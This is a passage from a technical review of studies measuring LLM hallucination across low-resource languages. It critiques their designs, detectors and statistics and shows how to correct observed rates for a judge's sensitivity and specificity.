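| Qwen3-14B | 1% / 2% | 3% / 4% | 8% / 12% | 17% / 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 8% / 13% | 20% / 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% / 1% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 9% | 18% / 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 8% | 15% / 19% |

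All five models had their lowest rates in English and their highest in Icelandic. Classifier errors could account for part of the Icelandic figure. Thoresen and Smart report the classifier's accuracy only for Danish and German, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages. The comparison between Danish and German is more reliable, since the classifier did almost equally well in both (an F1 of 0.87 and 0.86 on unsupported tokens). Every model did worse in Danish, with answer-level rates 1.3 to 3 times as high as in German.

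Those accuracy figures measure how well the classifier finds errors that GPT-5-mini invented. The study reports no human check of the classifier's labels on the five models' own answers. The correct answers in its training data were exact copies from the article, so it may wrongly flag a correct answer that is worded differently. Icelandic nouns change their endings by case, so a correct answer may need a different ending from the one in the article. The classifier also had no training on invented words or wrong endings, so the Icelandic rates are not a reliable measure of invalid Icelandic.

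The two Qwen3 models provide the best evidence on size because they belong to one family. The answer-level rate in Icelandic fell from 60% with 0.6 billion parameters to 26% with 14 billion. The evidence for larger models is weaker because the two Cogito models have different bases. Their Icelandic rates, 18% and 19%, differ by about ten answers out of 1,000, which could easily be chance.

The results can't show the effect of reasoning, because Thoresen and Smart do not say whether models with a thinking mode, such as Qwen3, ran with it on. This setting may matter more in Icelandic than in English. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The models' answers to knowledge questions depended more on their written reasoning in lower-resource languages, but their answers to questions that mainly required reasoning showed no such pattern.

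### Why the two rates can rank models differently

In Icelandic, Cogito-Llama-70B has the lowest token-level rate and Cogito-Qwen-32B has the lowest answer-level rate. The two rates are related by

token-level rate = A × d × ℓ,

where A is the answer-level rate, d is the share of tokens marked within the affected answers, and ℓ is the average length of the affected answers divided by the average length of all answers.

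Suppose two models each give 100 answers of ten tokens, so ℓ is 1. One model gets 18 answers entirely wrong, so 180 of its 1,000 tokens are hallucinated and both its rates are 18%. The other makes errors in 19 answers, with about eight tokens marked as hallucinated in each. Its answer-level rate is 19%, but its token-level rate is 15%. The two Cogito models have these rates, although their real answers may differ in length.

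Wordiness can also lower the token-level rate. The answers "Tallinn" and "The 1980 Summer Olympics took place in Tallinn" contain the same factual error, but every token of the short answer is wrong, while only a small part of the long one is. This matters when comparing thinking and non-thinking modes, because one mode may write longer answers. An evaluator should report both rates with the average answer length and exclude the chain of thought from the token count.

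### Answering from memory in 30 languages

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), a larger study, tested answers from memory and reached a different conclusion about resource level. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from the introductions of Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, and eleven standard models from six families answered them without seeing the articles. A detector built on Llama-3-8B then compared each answer with the article's introduction, and the researchers corrected the detector's counts for its known error rates.

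The average token-level hallucination rate was between 7% and 12%, depending on the model. Models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more than models with 7 to 9 billion (p = 0.01), but not in every model family. The smaller Llama and Qwen2.5 models hallucinated more than the larger ones, the two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly, and the larger Gemma 2 model hallucinated more than the smaller one.

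Models that officially support more languages had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.88. This is weak evidence that adding languages causes hallucination, because the correlation comes from a few model families, is barely significant (p = 0.049), and could reflect other differences between developers.

The hallucination rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.81%. Much of that gap comes from the correction. The detector found 69% of the hallucinated tokens in the Sindhi test data but only 33% in Hebrew, so the correction multiplied the Sindhi count by about 1.2 and the Hebrew count by about 2.5. Without it, the rates would be roughly 4.9% for Sindhi and 6.7% for Hebrew.

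### Why the studies disagree about resource level

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Thoresen and Smart | ul Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text supplied to the model | Yes | No |
| Answers | Reference answers copied from the article | Long answers, up to 1,024 tokens |
| Languages | 4 | 30 |
| Model size | 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | About 2 to 9 billion |
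| Detector | One per language, no correction | One for all languages, corrected |
| Higher rates in lower-resource languages | Yes | No correlation |

When a model is given the article, it mainly needs to read the language, so it will make mistakes if it reads Icelandic badly. To answer from memory, it must also have learned the fact. If it has never learned the fact in any language, asking in English will not help much.

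*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a test that varied the language and the country separately. Native speakers wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. The table gives average accuracy for two of the languages.

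| Subject | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11.2% |

Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points on American and British statistics, which the models often knew, but by only 9 points on Nigerian statistics, which they mostly did not know even in English. Letting the models answer the Yorùbá questions about Nigeria in English raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, so few of their failures came from difficulty in writing Yorùbá. If the questions in the 30-language study were mostly about things its small models did not know, a language's resource level would have made little difference to the results.

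Averages also hide large differences between models. On Nigerian statistics, GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English and 31% in Igbo, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 2%. Findings about the effect of resource level may therefore depend on which models a study includes.

Answer length could hide an effect too. The models in the 30-language study wrote longer answers in languages they handled better. The study counts a true detail as unsupported if it goes beyond a short Wikipedia introduction, so longer answers could raise the rate in high-resource languages. Ul Islam and colleagues also left out Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, among others, because GPT-4 wrote them too poorly to generate test data. Leaving out the languages where models are weakest makes a correlation harder to find.

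To settle the disagreement, an evaluator could ask the same questions in every language, as *NaijaFacts* does, once with a supporting text and once without. The evaluator would set the same length limit for all answers and have speakers of each language mark a sample. *NaijaFacts* counts refusals as wrong, so the new test would need to count false answers and abstentions separately. Running each model in both reasoning and standard modes would test the effect of reasoning.

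### Question answering in Indian languages

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 models on 10,265 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. The questions cover facts, mathematics, reasoning and language tasks. The benchmark records answers in the wrong language separately, then compares each one with the reference in the language the model used. A correct English answer to a Hindi question can therefore still earn credit in a second score.

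The main score is average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. With English instructions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.44, Qwen3-8B 0.42, Gemma3-27B 0.41 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.40. GPT-OSS is a reasoning family and Qwen3 has a thinking mode, so the ranking might suggest that reasoning reduces hallucination in Indian languages.

GPT-OSS and Qwen3 owe their lead to the maths questions, on which they scored about 0.8 and every other model scored below 0.3. Without maths, GPT-OSS-120B averages about 0.40, Qwen3-8B about 0.38 and Gemma3-27B, a standard model, at least 0.42. The order is the same whether the average weights questions or categories equally. The results can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in family, size and training data, and Terdalkar and colleagues don't report Qwen3's thinking setting.

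The five Gemma3 models give better evidence about size.

| Parameters | Main score | Answers in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.13 | 47% |
| 1 billion | 0.17 | 42% |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | 22% |
| 12 billion | 0.31 | 22% |
| 27 billion | 0.41 | 23% |

Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, but wrong-language answers stopped falling at 4 billion parameters. Giving instructions in the language of the question reduced wrong-language answers for most models. Qwen3-8B's rate, for example, fell from 29% to 22%, though its main score also fell, from 0.42 to 0.35. Mistral-NeMo's rate of wrong-language answers rose from 36% to 42%.

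Training on Indian languages gave mixed results. Krutrim-2, a model built for India, did slightly better than GPT-OSS and Gemma3 on facts about India and worse on general facts. Navarasa-2.0, which covers 11 Indian languages, did badly in every category.

These scores measure accuracy rather than hallucination. Exact-match scoring marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently, and it gives "I don't know" the same score as a false claim. Average scores on general facts ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 across subjects, but from 0.34 to 0.51 when the scorer allowed small differences in wording and answers in another language. The true-or-false questions had the highest scores in the benchmark, but their averages were between 0.45 and 0.59, and guessing would score about 0.5.

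### Questions that have no true answer

One category of *BHRAM-IL* resembles the null items of the word-form tests. For example, "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" has no answer because Indian states have chief ministers, so the correct response is "Invalid". Average scores were 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. In Odia, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.27 when the instructions were also in Odia.

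Questions that assume a falsehood, such as what lies at the edge of the flat Earth, were especially hard. Terdalkar and colleagues report a sharp drop in performance on these questions for larger models, including GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that larger models tend to build on a premise instead of challenging it. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model from a different developer, so size may not be the cause.

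A much larger English test found big differences between model families. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and removed any that appeared in a huge collection of text. Since none of these things exist, any answer that describes one is a hallucination. Gemma 3 12B gave such answers 73.3% of the time, Mistral 7B 33.9%, Qwen2.5-7B 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. These standard models are fairly close in size, so size can't explain most of the gap.

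Jung and Gonen also report that larger models and reasoning models often abstained less than smaller general models. The reasoning models they tested included GPT-OSS-20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which differ from the standard models in other ways besides reasoning.

The hallucination rate depends on how the question is worded. Averaged over six models, it was 16.2% when they were asked whether something exists and 33.4% when they were asked what it means. Models that abstained often on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones. A version of the test for low-resource languages should therefore include both invented and real things and use the same wording for both.

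*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, measures guessing on ordinary factual questions. Its non-hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model abstains. On SimpleQA, the rate works out to 67% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (52/78) and about 1% for o4-mini (1/76), although the two models answered nearly the same share correctly.

In both Arabic and English, all six Jais 3 models usually abstained when they could not give the right answer. Most of the other open models and two of the three leading commercial models in the comparison almost always guessed. These results come from runs with high-effort thinking, so they don't show whether thinking made the models more or less likely to abstain.

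### Conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin

Conversation is harder to score than question answering because a remark can have many good replies. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (Das, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 translated everyday English conversations into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and six models replied to them. Three automatic measures scored the replies:

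- ROUGE-L measures how many words a reply shares, in the same order, with a reference reply.
- FactCC is a classifier for factual consistency, originally developed for English summaries.
- A natural language inference (NLI) model judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

ROUGE-L does not capture hallucination. A good reply to "What kind of clothing do you like?" may share no words with the reference, and a false reply may share many. Every model scored below 4 out of 100 in every language. Mandarin had the lowest scores, mostly around 1 or less, but Das and colleagues conclude that it had the fewest hallucinations. Its scores may be low because written Mandarin has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would find hardly any matches.

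The other two measures, FactCC and NLI, give contradictory results. On one set of Hindi conversations, GPT-4o scored 99.9 on FactCC and 8.1 on NLI, while DeepSeek scored 91.0 and 49.3. The study treats a higher score as better on both, so GPT-4o is clearly ahead on FactCC but far behind on NLI.

The study's examples also mix irrelevant replies with fabricated ones. In Hindi, GPT-3.5 answered a question about the age of someone's children by offering to help, which is evasive but makes no false claim. Llama 3.1 replied to a conversation about exchanging currency with thanks for an invented gift of 1,000 yuan. Speakers would need to mark the two kinds of reply separately.

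The results can't support a conclusion about reasoning models because it is unclear which models produced the scores. The abstract lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but the results section lists "DeepSeek-R1-1.3B" and "Qwen-1.5-1.8B". The study also classifies Mandarin as low-resource while attributing the good Mandarin results to plentiful training data.

### Questions in Burmese and Armenian

Trivedi and colleagues tested four models on 99 questions in Burmese about mpox, a viral disease. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of answers that an NLI model classified as contradicting the reference answer. Vague answers lower this rate because they don't contradict the reference.

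SeaLLM, a Southeast Asian model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate of the four models, 5.05% with no examples in the prompt. Llama 70B had 8.1%, Gemini 2.5 had 11.4% and Llama 8B had 19.2%. But 40% to 50% of SeaLLM's answers were generic. When asked who is most at risk of catching mpox, it gave the nonsensical answer "diseases and symptoms", which would not necessarily count as a contradiction.

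The study also tested chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for step-by-step reasoning. These lowered the rate for all four models compared with prompts that contained only sample questions and answers. For Llama 70B, the rate fell from 17.1% to 9.1%, a difference of about eight answers out of 99. Every model's answers also became less similar in meaning to the references, so part of the improvement could come from vaguer answers. Prompting a standard model this way also doesn't test the effect of reasoning training.

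For Armenian, the researchers asked 50 questions, once with the background paragraph and once without it, and people checked the answers. The last two columns of the table show how many answers out of 50 the NLI model misclassified in each direction.

| Model | Paragraph | Reported rate | Correct answers called contradictions | False answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 26% | 9 | 9 |
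| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 32% | 11 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | yes | 30% | 17 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | no | 42% | 12 | 15 |
| HyGPT 10B | yes | 24% | 2 | 16 |
| HyGPT 10B | no | 56% | 0 | 11 |

All three models had higher rates without the paragraph, but the errors make the size of the increase unreliable. With the paragraph, HyGPT, a model built for Armenian, had the lowest reported rate, but the NLI model missed 16 of its false answers, compared with 9 for each of the other models. The counts for Gemini are also inconsistent, since a rate of 30% means 15 contradictions, but the human check lists 17 that were correct. The models differ in family, size and training, so the study cannot isolate the effect of size or reasoning.

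### A trained 8B model against a 70B model

*CCL-XCoT* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 questions about Singaporean culture in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts counted an answer as hallucination-free if it answered the question fully and contained no factual errors. For example, a model asked what "kampong spirit" is and where it comes from failed because it described the village solidarity correctly but left out its origins. Subtracting the hallucination-free rate from 100% would therefore overstate how often a model fabricates, because incomplete answers also count as failures.

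The method has two parts. The first trains the model to form similar internal representations of a sentence and its translation. The second trains it to reason and answer in English, then give the answer in the language of the question. After both parts, Llama 3.1 8B did better in every language tested than Llama 3.1 70B without this training.

| Model | English | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
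| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 42% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the training | 94% | 74% | 63% | 55% |

The smaller model had trained on 10,000 English examples from the same collection about Singaporean culture, and the larger one had not, so this result does not show that size is unimportant. A fair test of size would give both models the same training.

The study comes closer to testing reasoning when it compares training methods on one model. The table gives the hallucination-free rates for three of these methods.

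| Model | Training | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English examples only | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| Gemma 7B | Translation-based, no reasoning | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Gemma 7B | Reasoning in English first | 48% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English examples only | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation-based, no reasoning | 49% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning in English first | 50% | 41% | 43% |

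Compared with English-only training, reasoning training raised the rate in Tamil from 1% to 38% for Gemma and from 2% to 43% for Llama, but it also added examples in the test languages. The translation-based method, CrossIn, is a better comparison because it also transfers knowledge between languages but does not train the model to reason. Compared with CrossIn, reasoning training made almost no difference in Chinese and had opposite effects on the two models in Malay. In Tamil, the lowest-resource of the three languages, it raised the rate by 10 percentage points for Gemma and 17 for Llama.

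The gain in Tamil suggests that reasoning in English can help a model use what it learned in English, but CrossIn and the reasoning method used different training data. After English-only training, more than 90% of the Tamil hallucinations were irrelevant to the question. Reasoning training made the Tamil answers more relevant, and in Chinese and Malay it reduced unnecessary elaboration, a form of overgeneration. Zheng and colleagues do not give separate rates for these errors, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

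## Checking the judges and detectors that count hallucinations

Many published hallucination rates, including those that Thoresen and Smart obtained with token classifiers, are the share of output that a detector flagged. If the detector makes more mistakes in one language than in another, it can create a false gap between their measured rates or hide a real one.

### Producing a hallucination and recognising one

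Some benchmarks test whether a model can detect hallucinations in answers that somebody else wrote. This measures how well the model recognises hallucinations, not how often it produces them. A model that rarely invents facts may still be poor at detecting invented facts in other text.

Papers often blur this difference. Adib and colleagues present their Bengali benchmark, BenHalluEval, as a way to assess how far people can trust a model, but the seven models they score only answer "yes" or "no" about finished text. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports "hallucination detection" in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Its models see a correct text next to a version with one inserted error and have to name the type of error. A real detector would first have to determine whether the text contains an error. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on question answering, from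 88.6% in English to 81.2% in Hindi, but it had also written the errors.

### Scoring correct and fabricated answers separately

BenHalluEval has 1,000 correct answers for each of four tasks: questions about a passage, the same questions in a mix of Bengali and English, summaries of health questions, and maths word problems. GPT-5.4 wrote 12,000 fabricated answers to go with them. A model makes an error on Track A if it flags a correct answer, and on Track B if it passes a fabricated one. The overall score is the mean of the two error rates:

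BenHalluScore = ½ × (share of correct answers flagged + share of fabricated answers missed).

Lower scores are better. A model that flags everything has error rates of 100% and 0%, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The table gives the results for two of the tasks.

| Model | Bengali questions: correct flagged | Fabricated missed | Score | Maths: correct flagged | Fabricated missed | Score |
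|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| TigerLLM-9B | 18.4% | 38.2% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 85.5% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 48.0% | 29.2% | 38.6% | 19.9% | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.9% | 65.8% | 46.9% | 24.8% | 28.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 16.4% | 78.5% | 47.5% | 5.5% | 72.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 81.6% | 47.7% | 17.4% | 89.2% | 53.3% |
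| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 87.7% | 20.0% | 53.8% | 1.6% | 97.0% | 49.3% |

Mistral-Nemo's results show why a test needs both fabricated and correct answers. On Bengali questions, it missed only 20.0% of the fabricated answers, nearly as few as GPT-4.1 mini. But it also flagged 87.7% of the correct ones as fabricated, so it was rejecting most answers whether or not they were correct.

DeepSeek-R1-14B wrongly flagged 48.0% of the correct Bengali answers, yet it had the best score on maths. It gave a verdict on only 822 of the 1,000 Bengali answers, and the missing verdicts were counted as right, so the 48.0% is an underestimate. The model was wrong on 58.4% of the answers it judged. The 1,024-token output limit could have cut off some of its reasoning, although it gave a verdict on every maths solution under the same limit.

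The choice of questions also put DeepSeek-R1-14B at a disadvantage. Adib and colleagues kept only questions that it and two smaller standard models, from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, had all answered wrongly from memory. A model that has answered a question wrongly may be more likely to reject the right answer. GPT-4.1 mini wasn't used to select the questions. It is a standard model despite the paper's label, so the test includes only one reasoning model and can't show how reasoning affects recognition.

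Some of the fabricated answers are also not clearly hallucinations. A quarter of those for the Bengali questions are too vague or too specific, such as "some" when asked how many players are in a cricket team. The prompt told the models to answer "yes" if an answer contains unsupported or contradictory information. "Some" contains neither, so a model that accepted it would be following the instructions, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

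Qwen2.5-32B missed 30.6% of the fabricated answers in the mixed-language task and 65.8% in Bengali. Adib and colleagues suggest that Latin letters help the models draw on their stronger English. A simpler explanation may be that the models could tell correct and fabricated answers apart by script. According to their description of the method, the correct answers stayed in Bengali script while GPT-5.4 wrote the fabricated ones in Latin letters, but a caption elsewhere in the paper contradicts this and describes all the text as mixed-language. In any two-track test, the correct and fabricated answers should match in script, length and style.

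The paper also contains arithmetic errors. TigerLLM-9B missed 1,145 of 4,000 fabricated answers, which is 28.6%, not the reported 38.2%. Correcting this changes its score from 28.3% to 23.5%. Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on 1,000 correct answers add up to 1,050.

### What chain-of-thought prompting changed

Adib and colleagues also asked two standard models to work step by step before giving a verdict. The table shows both error rates before and after this change.

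| Model and task | Correct answers flagged | Fabricated answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, questions | 87.7% → 93.3% | 20.0% → 5.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo, summaries | 70.5% → 45.4% | 9.9% → 14.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo, maths | 1.6% → 0.1% | 97.0% → 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 13.8% → 83.3% | 81.6% → 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 31.8% → 64.9% | 25.8% → 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 17.4% → 28.7% | 89.2% → 75.6% |

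In the only clear reversal, Llama switched from passing most answers to the Bengali questions to flagging most of them, and its score barely moved, from 47.7% to 48.1%. Mistral-Nemo's verdicts became even more one-sided on questions and maths, but its score on summaries improved from 40.2% to 29.8%. Adib and colleagues dismiss this improvement because they say the model flagged over 90% of the correct summaries, but their table gives 45.4%.

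The "before" figures for questions in this table come from the paper's main results. The paper's chain-of-thought table repeats the mixed-language task's figures under the label for Bengali questions, so it is unclear which task the "after" figures describe.

The prompts may explain Llama's reversal. The ordinary prompt for questions includes the passage, but the printed chain-of-thought prompt contains only the question and the answer. Without the passage, a model cannot check whether the text supports the answer, so it may flag correct answers. A fair comparison would give the judge the same material with both prompts.

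### Correcting a rate for the detector's errors

Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. The detector's flags include the hallucinations it catches and the correct answers it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

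true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to the share of correct answers, and it works equally well for the share of hallucinated ones.

A detector can flag the same share of answers in two languages even when their true hallucination rates differ. Suppose it flags 17% of a model's answers in each language and has a sensitivity of 0.85 in both. If its specificity is 0.95 in the first language, the true rate there is (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 15%. If its specificity is 0.88 in the second, the true rate there is (0.17 − 0.12) / (0.85 − 0.12), or about 7%.

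The same detector can also report a gap between languages where none exists. If the true rate were 7% in both languages, it would report about 11% in the first and 17% in the second. The gap would arise only because the detector raises more false alarms in the second language, but a reader would conclude that the model hallucinates more there.

#### How many labels the correction needs

People have to label a sample of answers to measure sensitivity and specificity, and a small sample makes the corrected rate uncertain. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which for hallucinations is

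[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate and n the number of answers the detector checked. People labelled m₀ answers as correct and m₁ as hallucinated. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

With 1,000 checked answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the corrected rates in the first example are 15% ± 6 points and 7% ± 9 points. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the languages differ. In the second language, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because nearly all the answers are correct. Labelling 1,000 correct answers instead of 100 would reduce that language's margin from 9 points to 4. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the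 rest.

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses at random. DeepSeek-R1-14B's reported error rates on Bengali questions give it a J of 0.23. A judge this weak is of little use even after correction, because an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of more than four points in the corrected rate.

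#### Why each model and mode needs its own error rates

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so measuring them on one model's answers and applying them to every model saves work but can give misleading results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with English exam questions. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one case from the study, applying shared error rates to both models made the more accurate model appear clearly worse.

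The same problem could affect a comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes. If answers written after a long chain of thought are longer or more persuasive, a judge may miss more of their errors. An evaluator should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each mode, even though both modes belong to one model.

An alternative called PPI++ starts with the hallucination rate that people found in a labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on the sample. The fraction is smaller for a worse judge, so the judge's errors affect the estimate less. In Fiedler's simulations, this method was more stable than the formula above when J was low. But the labelled sample has to represent the answers under test, so a set with equal numbers of correct and fabricated answers is unsuitable.

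### How well detectors work in low-resource languages

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compared four standard models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Its most accurate kind of detector is a small network that reads a model's internal signals as the model begins to answer and predicts whether the answer will be wrong. The paper measured accuracy by AUROC, the percentage chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

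The table shows how far the models' accuracy and the detector's AUROC fell from their English values, on average.

| Questions | Language | Fall in model accuracy | Fall in detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Bengali | 64% | 6% |
| Capitals | Urdu | 66% | 11% |
| Science exams | Bengali | 31% | 18% |
| Humanities exams | Bengali | 36% | 22% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors' performance drops much less than the models'. The percentages exaggerate this difference, because accuracy on capitals can fall to almost zero but a useless detector still has an AUROC of 50. A detector that fell from the English average of 79 to guessing would lose only 37%. The conclusion still holds for capitals when performance is compared with guessing, since the detector lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing in Bengali. It does not hold for the four-option multiple-choice exams,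 where both the models and the detector lost about half of their advantage over guessing on the science questions.

The rule used to label answers on capitals also inflates the fall in accuracy. It counts an answer as a hallucination unless the answer contains the exact spelling of the reference, but a place name can have several Bengali spellings. When a person checked 50 of the largest model's answers on capitals in each language, the rule was right for 90% in English but only 82% in Bengali. Most of the mistakes outside English were correct answers marked wrong. If all the Bengali mistakes were of this kind, the model's accuracy in Bengali would be about 55% rather than 37%.

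Detectors also transferred poorly from one language to another. When Datta and colleagues trained a version of the detector on English alone, its average AUROC on capitals was about 80 in English but only about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu, close to guessing. Training on all five languages together raised the Bengali and Urdu scores to 71 and 67. An evaluator therefore needs labelled examples in the test language.

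A detector can have the same AUROC in two languages and still produce far more false alarms in one of them at the same threshold, because AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers. A stable AUROC is therefore not enough to compare hallucination rates. Correcting those rates requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold used.

#### Scientific answers in four Indian languages

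The SHROOM-CAP shared task asked teams to mark whether a model's answer about a research paper contained factual or fluency mistakes. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine languages and classifies four of them as low-resource. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for factual mistakes in those four. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for answers with mistakes and the F1 for answers without.

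| Language | Best team | Second team | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Gujarati | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Malayalam | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Telugu | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the other five languages, the best scores ranged from 0.76 in Spanish to 0.92 in English. The teams had training data only for those five and did not learn which other languages to expect until the final test began, so the gap reflects their lack of preparation as well as the languages themselves. The results also depend heavily on one team, which made 1,514 of the 1,571 submissions and had the best factuality score in all four low-resource languages. In Malayalam and Telugu, the only other team did no better than random labels.

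Scores for detecting fluency mistakes show no such divide. The best score in Telugu was 0.89, the highest of the nine languages, compared with 0.70 in English and 0.63 in Italian. A detector's results on false claims are therefore weak evidence of how well it finds fluency mistakes, and an evaluator should validate it on each separately.

#### Government information in four South African languages

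*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested whether models recognise false statements about South African government services. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts from official pages and changed a name, date, number or place in each, making the same change in English and the other language. One false statement gives people two years instead of six months to claim unemployment insurance. The table gives the F1 scores of four standard models that judged the statements from memory.

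| Model | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 51.2 |

Every model did worse in every South African language than in English, mostly because it missed more false statements. On average, models missed 21.7% of the false statements in the other language despite catching them in English, but wrongly flagged only 4.7% of the true statements despite accepting them in English.

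A judge with this weakness could make hallucination look rarer in a low-resource language than it is. Suppose the true hallucination rate is 30% in both English and isiZulu. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 in English would report 29%. If these fell to 0.65 and 0.90 in isiZulu, it would report about 27% there. At a true rate of 5%, the same judge would report 9% in English and 13% in isiZulu, because false alarms make up more of the count when hallucinations are rare. The direction of the error depends on the true rate, so an evaluator can't assume that a weak judge overstates hallucination.

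Giving the models relevant facts before each judgement raised their F1 by 13.5 points in the South African languages and 5.6 points in English. Ralethe and Buys describe these gains as an upper limit, since a real search would often return worse information. The gains still suggest that a judge should have the source or a reference to check against instead of relying on its memory.

Some of the apparent misses may come from faulty test items. When native or near-native speakers checked 2,000 pairs of statements, both annotators rejected 158 (8%). Fabricated examples are also simpler than many real hallucinations, because each contains a single planned error.

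### Reasoning models as judges

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models, which can compare a text with its source step by step, are better judges of translations and of summaries of English news articles. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and human scores, with the reasoning model first. The consistency column shows how well the models judged whether a summary's claims agree with the article.

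| Reasoning model / standard model | Hebrew to English translation | Consistency of English summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (medium effort) / GPT-4o-mini | 0.404 / 0.435 | 0.235 / 0.430 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.398 / 0.394 | 0.565 / 0.331 |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.365 / 0.420 | 0.228 / 0.293 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.338 / 0.390 | 0.540 / 0.449 |
| R1 Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.325 / 0.335 | 0.251 / 0.312 |

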